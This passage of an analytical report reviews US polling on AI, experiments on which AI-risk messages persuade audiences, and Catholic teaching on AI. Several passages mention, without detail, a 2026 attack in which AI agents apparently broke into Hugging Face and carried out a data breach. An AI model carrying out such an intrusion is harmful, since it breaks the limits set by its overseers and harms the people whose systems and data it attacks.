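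Electricity is on the list because of data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Complaints about them are as much about living near an industrial site as about the technology. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Americans objected to data centres over electricity bills, water consumption and the environment. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups describe them as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some also suspected the buildings would be used to watch people.

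Polls can show that people worry about a harm without showing how much harm has happened. After the November 2026 elections, Sacred Heart University polled voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey. According to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026), more than seven in ten were concerned about misleading political content made with AI, and more than half believed they had come across political content that used AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank wary of regulation, argues in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that AI disinformation once again did not become a direct problem in the election. Voters can reasonably worry about something that has not yet changed a result, but their belief that they saw a fake is weak evidence that they did. In Fox's survey of early March, 60 per cent were confident that they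 could tell when something was AI-generated, but the survey did not test whether they could.

### Age and party

Young adults use AI more than older adults do and, by most measures, like it less. In NBC's March poll, AI's net rating (the share of voters with a positive view minus the share with a negative one) was minus 44 among those aged 18 to 34, minus 41 among women under 50, and plus 2 among men over 50. In the October poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over.

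Two other results point the opposite way. In Fox's January survey, 45 per cent of voters under 30 said AI had helped them personally and 28 per cent said it had harmed them, compared with 26 and 20 per cent of all voters. In a Blue Rose poll, people aged 18 to 34 were optimistic about AI's future development by 11 points, while those aged 65 and over were pessimistic by 4. Young people may find AI useful and still resent what they expect it to do to their careers. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on Democratic campaigns in 2026, told *Newsweek*'s panel that younger union members in Michigan feared taking on debt to learn skills that AI would make worthless. Small samples add to the confusion, since a poll of 1,000 voters may include only about 150 under 30, and the margin of error for that group is about eight points either way.

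Differences between the parties are modest. In the October poll, 63 per cent of Democrats, 58 per cent of independents and 47 per cent of Republicans called AI bad for society. In NBC's March poll, 56 per cent of Democrats viewed AI negatively and 20 per cent positively, while Republicans were evenly split. In the Sacred Heart poll, however, Republicans were slightly more concerned than Democrats about misleading political content, by more than 75 per cent to 69.

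On the gravest risks, the party gap ran in opposite directions in two polls. In Fox's early March survey, Republicans were among the groups most concerned that AI would take control of humans: 58 per cent of them were extremely or very concerned, as were 63 per cent of very conservative voters. In an October poll, 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 40 per cent of Democrats.

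The wording may explain the reversal. A conservative who distrusts technology companies can fear that machines will run people's lives without expecting them to kill everybody. Another possible explanation is that Republicans with no firm view of their own adopted President Trump's. By October he had called warnings about AI a "hoax", met technology executives at the White House and announced that they would police themselves. Separating the two explanations would require answers to the same question from before and after he spoke.

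Loyalty to whoever is in power affects other answers too. In January, 57 per cent of voters who identified with Trump's MAGA movement trusted the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent of all voters. Many of the MAGA voters were probably expressing confidence in Trump rather than in a regulator.

### How wording changes the answer

Pollsters who ask similar questions get similar answers. In Fox's January survey, about 60 per cent of voters thought AI was moving too fast and 30 per cent thought the pace was right. Blue Rose asked about the pace of AI's advance in the same week and got 57 and 26 per cent. Fox's pollsters reached people by telephone and text message, while Blue Rose used online panels, so how firms recruit people does not seem to make much difference here. When their results differ, differences in the questions are a likelier cause.

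Polls with only two answers miss the many people who have no strong feeling about AI. NBC found in March that 26 per cent of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46 per cent had negative ones, while more than a quarter were neutral or gave no opinion. Six weeks later, Fox found that 43 per cent had a favourable opinion and 54 per cent an unfavourable one. Fox's favourable figure was higher because nearly all its respondents chose a side, not because AI had become more popular.

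Fox and NBC also got different results when they asked which party would handle AI better. In Fox's poll, 51 per cent of voters chose the Democrats and 46 per cent chose the Republicans. NBC's poll let people answer that neither party was good or that both were about the same. In that poll, 57 per cent gave one of those answers, and about 20 per cent chose each party. NBC's figures suggest that most voters have not connected AI to either party, and Bill McInturff, one of the pollsters, called the issue "up for grabs". A Democratic strategist could use Fox's figures to argue that AI is a winning issue.

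Blue Rose got opposite results from two questions about AI on the same slide. Asked about "the long-term impact of Artificial Intelligence on society as a whole", 18 per cent were optimistic and 39 per cent pessimistic. Asked about "the future development" of AI, 44 per cent were optimistic and 41 per cent pessimistic. The mention of society may have made people think of unemployment, and the mention of development may have made them think of better gadgets. Many more people were also unsure about the first question. An advocate who wanted to show that Americans fear AI could accurately quote the first result, and an industry lobbyist could accurately quote the second.

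Interpreting a poll therefore requires knowing who wrote the question and how they hoped to use the answer. Blue Rose asked people what the government should prioritise in managing AI. One choice was to help workers who lose their jobs, even at some cost to technology companies' profits. The other was to help American companies out-compete the rest of the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents preferred helping workers by 58 per cent to 20. An industry group would hardly have described its own position as eliminating American jobs, and would surely have got a better result with its own wording.

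Advocacy groups on the safety side also pay for polls. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The Institute campaigns for that position and released the poll alongside a statement calling for a ban. The result is still plausible, because Blue Rose, whose main interest is in jobs and prices, found that 69 per cent expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful. But few people had thought about superhuman AI before a pollster asked, and their opinions may change when they hear arguments about a ban's drawbacks.

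### How high AI ranks

Blue Rose also ranked 39 issues by how important people considered them, in a slide deck that includes polls up to March 2026. AI came 29th, although its importance had risen more over the past year than that of any other issue. An issue near the bottom has more room to rise than one near the top. Campaigners can use the result to argue either that AI is a low priority for the public or that it is becoming a higher one.

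People can be concerned about AI without considering it a top issue. The clearest evidence is a survey of 3,008 registered voters that *The Argument*, an American online magazine, ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

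If 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely and 25 per cent thought so but left AI off their list of top issues, only about 2 per cent thought so and listed it. The other 4 per cent who listed AI did not think extinction likely. So roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) ranked AI as a top issue, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these figures approximate, but voters who expect AI to wipe out humanity are apparently hardly more likely to make it a priority than those who do not.

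Voters may not care, but that result also has more charitable explanations. A voter who could choose only two issues may have picked rent and health care because those bills are due this month. Someone who expects extinction in 300 years has little reason to vote on it now. Others may see no point in prioritising a problem that they doubt the government can handle, a doubt shared by most voters in Fox's poll. And some people probably called extinction "likely" out of general pessimism, without planning their lives around it.

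Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but supported one in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compared the situation to abortion. Polls had long shown that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but how badly overturning it would hurt the Republicans became clear only after the Court did so in 2022. If the comparison holds, the low priority voters give AI today is a poor guide to the priority they would give it after a wave of layoffs. But the layoffs may come slowly or not at all, and AI may remain 29th.

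### The November 2026 midterms

Several pollsters asked voters what had mattered to them in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and the answers about AI seem to contradict each other.

| What pollsters asked | Could voters choose AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exit poll: choose the country's most important issue from a list of six | No | AI does not appear |
| Exit poll: rate AI and data centres as a factor in your vote | Only together with data centres | 23% "crucial", 33% "a major factor" |
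| Cygnal: what drove your vote | Yes | 1% |

An exit poll surveys people who have just voted, and this one also used interviews by post, telephone and online to include those who voted early. *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports NBC's figures. From a list of six issues, 39 per cent of voters chose the economy, 33 per cent the state of democracy, 14 per cent immigration, 8 per cent health care, 4 per cent foreign policy and 3 per cent crime. AI was not on the list, so these results don't show whether voters cared about it.

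When the exit pollsters asked about AI and data centres separately from other issues, 56 per cent of voters called them crucial or a major factor. Yet Buchanan told *Newsweek*'s panel that AI was "literally the bottom option" in Cygnal's polling, with 1 per cent. Mills reports neither the sample nor the exact wording, so the figure calls for some caution, but asking about an issue on its own should produce a much higher number than offering it as one option among several.

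Suppose a voter is angry about grocery prices, frightened for democracy and opposed to a data centre planned near her house. If a pollster asks about each issue separately, she can call all three crucial. If she has to choose one, she chooses grocery prices, and the poll doesn't record her concern about the data centre. The percentages of people choosing each issue must add up to 100, unlike the percentages rating each issue crucial.

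Suppose that the 23 per cent who called AI and data centres crucial each called four other issues crucial as well, and were equally likely to put any of the five first. AI would then come first for fewer than 5 per cent of voters. The share would fall to Cygnal's 1 per cent if only about one in 23 of that group put AI first, which is easy to believe in an election dominated by prices and Trump.

A candidate deciding what to put in her one television advertisement should look at the question that makes people choose among issues, because it shows what AI has to compete with. Once she is in office and voting on a dozen bills a week, she would learn more from the ratings, which indicate how many people might be annoyed if she ignored AI. Ratings tend to overstate an issue's importance, though, because people can easily call something a major factor, and most like to think they weighed everything.

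The exit pollsters also combined two subjects in one question. A retired couple who have never used a chatbot but expect a data centre to raise their electricity bill could call "AI and data centres" crucial, and so could a programmer who fears for her job and has no opinion about data centres. A builder who wants the construction work could give the same answer and vote the opposite way. The total doesn't show how many voters of each kind there were. Almost all of the 23 per cent may have been thinking about data centres, in which case hardly anyone considered AI itself crucial. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes what appears to be the same result as a finding that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. A campaigner against existential risk could just as easily present it as a finding about AI.

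Voting patterns suggest that opposition to data centres seldom overrode party loyalty. CBS News reports that large majorities opposed having one built in their community, and that most of these opponents voted for Democrats. But most Republicans opposed it too, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In the Ohio Senate race, CBS News (2026) reported on election night that opponents of local data centres backed the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, as did voters who rated the economy badly. Many of them were no doubt the same people, and they might have voted for him even if nobody had proposed a data centre. By contrast, in local ballots on data centres, where voters did not have to weigh their objection against concerns such as grocery prices, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests.

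Cygnal also found strong feeling when it asked a different question, about which industries the Democrats should crack down on. Respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. This question also grouped AI companies with data centres, and it assumed that some industry should face a crackdown. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence. Voters who would not choose a candidate because of AI may be quite pleased if the winner regulates it.

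The news reports also differ on how many voters thought that AI would mostly harm society. CNN's early figures put the share at 57 per cent, while a report of NBC's figures put it at two-thirds. The gap is probably not due to the adjustments that exit pollsters make as votes come in, which explain many small discrepancies on election night. TheBlaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives CNN's early results for other questions, and they are almost identical to the NBC results in Adevărul. Democracy was the top issue for 32 per cent of voters in CNN's results and 33 per cent in NBC's, and 62 and 63 per cent respectively disapproved of Trump. If the adjustments moved those answers by one point, they are unlikely to have moved the answer about AI by nine or ten.

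The two reports more likely counted different people. For example, if about 14 per cent of voters gave no clear answer, leaving them out would raise 57 per cent to two-thirds. That is a guess, but 57 per cent is the safer figure because it is close to what NBC found in March and what the October poll found with similar questions. By either figure, a clear majority of voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and CBS News also reports that most did.

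### After the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face attack in July and the insiders' warnings in September gave the public more reasons to worry. It is hard to tell whether they changed many minds, because nobody seems to have published polls that put the same question to similar samples in June and October.

Overall opinion looks the same before and after. In March, 57 per cent of voters thought that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and in October 57 per cent of adults called AI bad for society. Belief in extinction looks slightly higher, with 27 per cent of voters calling it likely in early June and 33 per cent of adults seeing a high risk of it in October. But the extinction polls differed in wording ("likely" and "high risk") and in population (registered voters and all adults). A change of wording moved the share of optimists in Blue Rose's polling from 18 to 44 per cent, so wording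 could easily explain the six-point difference in belief in extinction or hide a real shift of the same size.

The attack should have raised concern about hacking more than about any other harm, and in October more people rated hacking a high risk than any other harm the pollsters reported. But without an earlier poll, it is impossible to know whether hacking already ranked first, since Americans had been reading about data breaches for years before an AI carried one out.

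Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed *The Argument*'s poll with Jain in June, worried that only a crisis would raise the issue's salience. AI came last on Cygnal's list four months after the agents broke into Hugging Face, so if he was right, that attack was not a big enough crisis.

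## Which messages about AI risk change people's minds

No poll shows how many minds the Hugging Face attack changed. The effect of a single message is easier to measure, because researchers can show it to people and then question them. In a randomised experiment, they choose at random who sees the message and ask everyone the same questions. Random selection makes the groups similar in other respects, so a large difference in their answers is probably due to the message. A cheaper method is to question one group before and after they see the message, but this doesn't show how much their answers would have changed anyway. People who are asked the same question before and after reading an article about AI can also guess what the researcher hopes to hear.

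### Articles about extinction

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, recruited 350 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. It gave each of seven groups of 50 a different article or video about the risk of extinction from AI. Average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose in every group, as did the average estimate of how likely extinction was.

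| News item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* (Yudkowsky) | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |
| *Time* (Barten and Yampolskiy) | about 4 | 1.3 |

The Observatory also asked people to name three events that could wipe out humanity. AI featured more prominently in the second answers of 52 per cent of those who read *The Economist*, but of only about 30 per cent in the two Fox groups. The Observatory thinks trust explains the difference, since more than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in the most effective outlets and only about 58 per cent trusted Fox. That may be right, but the items also differed in length, author and argument. *Time* is an awkward case for the theory, because the same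 magazine published both the article that raised estimates most and one of the two that raised them least. (Otto Barten, who co-wrote the weaker one, runs the Observatory, so it can hardly have rigged the test in his favour.)

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger describes a better-designed test from her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, another read a hopeful one about efforts to prevent it, a third read one that moved from fear to hope, and a control group read none of them.

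The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk most. Nine per cent of its readers rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and the share rating it extremely low was a third of the control group's. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. Roniger found that readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work and found the article more credible. A campaigner might conclude that fear helps build support for a pause, but that people also need to hear that a regulator could succeed.

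Roniger urges caution about her results because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each emotion, so the frightening one may have done well for some other reason, such as better examples.

An experiment from early 2026 suggests that a text's content matters more than its style. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans neutral articles about AI, some of which described the systems in human terms, as thinking and deciding. The wording made little or no difference to almost every opinion they measured. A separate group of 97 read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The data were about 37 times more probable if confidence in testing had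 changed than if it had not, and about 147,000 times more probable if views of AI's effect on society had changed. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change.

The same 97 people hardly changed their minds about whether AI would replace workers, and the result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. This is surprising, since they had read several pages about catastrophe. Hou and colleagues avoided repetition by asking different questions about control before and after the reading, which may have hidden a change. They did the same for safety testing, so that result is less solid than it looks. Still, frightening articles may worsen people's general opinion of AI more reliably than they convince anyone of a particular danger.

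The Observatory, Roniger, and Hou and colleagues all questioned people in the same session in which they read the messages, so the results don't show whether anyone felt differently a week later.

### The Harvard book talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what a Harvard audience thought before and after Nate Soares spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and put counterarguments to him, and then took questions. The main question put to the audience was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies go on developing it largely unimpeded.

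Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 per cent, partly because of how the answers were recorded. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so a few people changing range could move the median by 20 points.

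The 15 people who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine raised theirs, none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were able to get more from the counterarguments, but only two experts changed their estimates, which is too few to need an explanation.

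The audience had chosen to attend a talk about how AI may kill everyone. Even before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. Their median estimate of 50 per cent was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though the researchers were not asked to assume that companies would go unimpeded. The result may not hold for other people, and could understate or overstate the effect on them. A sceptical audience might have moved further, because people who already agree have less room to move, but the sceptics who stayed away may be the hardest to persuade.

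The survey also had no control group, which would be a problem even if the audience had been perfectly representative of America. Part of the six-point rise may come from answering the question twice, thinking about it for an hour, or not wanting to disappoint a speaker in the same room, although the survey was anonymous. If a similar audience had raised its estimates by two points after a lecture on black holes, only about four of the six points would be due to Soares. The organisers could have invited twice as many people as the hall would hold, assigned the seats by lottery, and also surveyed the people who missed out. That would have measured the talk's effect on people who wanted to hear it, but not on others.

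Forty people answered only the first survey. If they dropped out because the talk annoyed them, the published result is too favourable. Soares was also studying the effect of his own speech. He and Kestin disclose most of these weaknesses.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of extinction warnings object to their side effects more than to their content. They argue that focusing on a speculative catastrophe draws attention away from harms like biased software, fake pornography and lost jobs, and that this benefits the companies responsible for those harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday while AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also said that exaggerated apocalyptic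 fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI draws ordinary people's attention away from its immediate harms. They ran three experiments on Prolific between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing quality wouldn't affect the results.

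Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have. If extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does.

The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is as if about one reader in four moved up a point and the rest didn't change their rating. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third may be due to chance.

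The best evidence for the distraction claim comes from the second experiment, in which readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5 per cent threshold should produce three or four false positives by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the threshold. Their third experiment repeated the test with 4,800 people, who rated every statement about each kind of outcome instead of one picked at random. The rating was 0.11 points higher than the control group's, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The reported figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely in that experiment. The third experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and measured opinions more thoroughly, but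 the second is a reason not to treat the question as settled.

In every group of the third experiment, including those shown headlines about extinction, participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on the experiments, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her version is better because the critics were making at least two claims. One is that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms. The experiments are strong evidence against this, at least for people shown five headlines once. The other claim is that such talk takes up institutions' time and money, which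 the experiments did not examine.

Survey experiments leave open how messages about AI risk affect funding and regulatory attention, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also concludes. A person rating harms can give two of them 9 out of 10, but a newspaper has only one front page, a parliamentary committee has a limited number of days for hearings, and a foundation that funds research on rogue AI can't spend the same money on research into biased hiring software. Editors and lawmakers also listen to lobbyists, experts and rivals, whose influence a survey doesn't capture.

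To test whether attention to extinction draws institutions away from present harms, researchers would have to count hearings, grants or articles on those harms as attention to extinction rose and fell, and compare the counts with what they would otherwise have expected. The Swedish opinion pages described earlier provide a little of this evidence, and it counts against the critics. But it may not apply to legislatures, because a newspaper can add an opinion piece more easily than a legislature can find time for another hearing.

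### Extinction or jobs?

People who believe a warning don't always act on it. In *The Argument*'s poll, voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were hardly more inclined than others to make AI a priority. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should therefore talk to the public about jobs and children. They take extinction seriously themselves, and they hope anger over familiar harms will push lawmakers into measures such as independent audits and safety tests before release, which would also guard against catastrophe.

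They give three psychological reasons why extinction messages should fail. First, people avoid reminders of their own death and dismiss them to protect themselves. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so stories about rapidly self-improving AI feel unrealistic. Third, people engage best with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover, whereas any parent can imagine losing a child. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and summits of 2023, while searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025 after news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot.

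Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw sets of four messages, fifteen times, and each time picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and inequality and mental health did poorly. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

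This is decent evidence of which messages people prefer, but not of the messages' effects. The method only compares each message with the other 17, so the ranking would be the same whether all of them led people to protest or none did. There was no control group, and nobody checked whether participants signed anything. Three messages is also a small number for judging a theme. Without one message about AI as a therapist, the mental health average would have been about zero, meaning people picked those messages as best and worst equally often. One badly worded message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way.

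The psychological part is even weaker. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Roniger's frightening article raised both perceived risk and support for a pause more than the hopeful one did, which would be surprising if people dismissed reminders of death. The winning theme also has a problem, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

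Soares holds nearly the opposite view. In the discussion under his essay *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, he says that many people who fear superintelligence talk about something else, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, because they expect listeners to accept it more readily. He thinks this is a serious mistake because the substitute is often no easier to accept, it takes time away from the real concern, and listeners can tell that the speaker is holding something back. It can also make enemies of people who agree about extinction but not about the lesser issue. He argues that when people speak plainly but sound ashamed of their view, their failure to persuade is not a fair test of plain speaking.

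Soares's evidence is mostly his own conversations, including some with elected officials. One critic in the same discussion replied that officials had become more receptive because AI had improved, not because anyone had spoken more boldly. Soares also recalled advising the backers of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to focus on extinction. He thought this would probably make the bill less likely to pass, but he expected it to improve the public conversation and make the bill matter more if it did pass.

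The message test doesn't refute Soares, because a stranger choosing among one-line slogans is in a different position from a senator questioning an expert. Trippenbach and colleagues also have a different goal from his. They want large numbers of people to pressure politicians, and a shared grievance may be enough for that. Soares wants listeners to understand one particular danger. People mobilized by concern about chatbots and children could be satisfied with parental controls, a risk Trippenbach and colleagues concede.

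Campaigners were still arguing about this in 2026. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns about extinction, says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a movement built on people's everyday complaints will drop the issue of extinction and waste its experts' credibility.

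Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how groups of conservative and liberal men and women responded to a script about AI in July and August. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about what they were hearing. The script began with jobs, children and privacy, went on to catastrophe, and ended with proposals such as government testing and a compulsory off switch. Participants supported the proposals whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction to get support for some of the rules they want.

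### Who delivers the warning

The July script told people to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had said they should. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack, and it reports a sizeable effect. The July groups thought the catastrophic risks were conjecture, while the August groups treated them as plausible, and many people in those groups were horrified. Most had never heard of the attack, even though it had been in the news for weeks.

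An event may persuade conservatives better than an executive does, but we can't tell from these sessions. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and it made other changes to the script at the same time that could also have helped. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the risks sounded like Hollywood.

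To measure the effect of a message's source, researchers have to keep the wording the same and change only the source. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) provides raw data from an experiment that varied the source. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults received information about AI risk from one of six sources: scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI system. The data include participants' trust in AI before and after, their fear of AI, and how credible they found the information. Even if one source were clearly the most persuasive in China, it might not be in the United States, where people differ over whether to trust the government or the press.

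*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for beneficial uses of AI. Campaigners against extinction risk would struggle to use this approach because scientists disagree about the danger. The campaigners could truthfully say that many experts want the risk taken seriously, but not that most expect a catastrophe.

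Nobody seems to have published an experiment that attributes the same warning about AI to a scientist, a company head, a politician and a member of the clergy. Priests and pastors would be worth including because they speak every week to people who may never read *The Economist*, and because they have no financial stake in an AI company.

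## What churches and other religious bodies have said, and whom they reach

The Catholic Church has been the most active religious body on AI. The pope's statements make news in most countries, and church officials have been talking to technology companies for about ten years. Protestant, Jewish and Muslim statements tend to be shorter, and most come from bodies with less authority over their members.

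### The Vatican before the encyclical

Church leaders' contacts with Silicon Valley executives go back to a series of conversations called the Minerva Dialogues. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI amid increased reliance* (2026) lists Google and LinkedIn among the companies that took part. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that works mainly on medical ethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, and Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign it. Signatories endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The Call had no inspectors or penalties, so companies risked little by signing it.

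Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI in his peace message for 1 January 2024. That June, he told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova* ("old and new"), a long note on how artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence. It covered education, health care, work and war. According to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the note also called for regulatory decisions at several levels of society, in line with subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest body able to handle a matter should do so. The note considered AI that might one day match or surpass people at every intellectual task. In its passage on war, it acknowledged that some researchers think the technology poses an existential risk, and it called for serious attention to the danger.

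Francis died that April. His successor, Leo XIV, is an American who studied mathematics at university. Within days of his election, he told the cardinals that AI was part of another industrial revolution, and that he had taken his name partly from Leo XIII, who published *Rerum novarum*, an encyclical on the condition of workers, in 1891. Angelus News' *Leo's encyclical on AI is coming* (2026) lists many later remarks. He warned priests not to let chatbots write their homilies, and he told legislators from 68 countries that AI should serve people and not replace them. When a student from Honolulu asked him about using ChatGPT for homework, he advised using it so that "if it disappeared tomorrow, you would still know how to think".

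### Leo's argument

Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum* (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He presented the text, which is about 80 pages long, at the Vatican on 25 May. An encyclical is one of the Church's most authoritative teaching documents (Australian Catholic University, *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical*, 2026), so it carries more weight than a note from two Vatican departments.

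Pope Leo XIV's argument begins with human dignity. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) reports his view that people have worth simply because they exist, whatever their abilities, wealth or choices, so a machine that reasons faster than a person doesn't make the person worth less. Transhumanism treats illness, old age and disability as limits for technology to overcome. Leo rejects it because he thinks people often flourish through their limits. He also denies that an AI system could be a person, because it has no body and does not grow inwardly through experience.

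Leo also writes that technology is "never neutral" because it expresses the interests of the people behind it. For example, a hospital that buys software to decide which patients to treat first is also buying the developer's idea of what counts as urgent. Leo thinks AI mostly strengthens people who already have money, expertise and data. A small group can then influence what everyone else reads, buys and votes for, and the public has no way to check on them. His criticism includes companies with good intentions. Some developers, including Anthropic, train their models on a written "constitution" of values, and Leo objects to a few people deciding what a moral AI is.

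He proposes to "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from a competitive mentality that he sees in business and in the contest for people's minds as well as among armies. He does not want to abandon the technology. He considers regulation necessary but insufficient, presumably because companies and countries could obey every rule and still race one another. At the launch he said he had chosen a word as strong as "disarm" because "this moment needs words capable of attracting attention".

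Leo wants people to remain responsible for every lethal decision in war, investigators to be able to trace the decisions of military systems, and new international law to govern automated weapons. He complains that employees often have to keep up with machines that should have been designed around them, and he asks governments to protect jobs and tax wealthier people more heavily. He describes the collection of health and genetic data by a few powerful firms as a new colonialism, and he wants people to decide who uses their data and for whose benefit. He asks states for stricter regulation at home and a shared international framework to curb the technological arms race.

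These requests are mostly general. Leo does not specify a tax rate, a treaty text or a test that a model must pass. He said at the launch that the Church had no technical answers and did not want to displace experts. In Kingdon's terms, he contributed to the problem stream and left the policy stream to others.

### Extinction and loss of control

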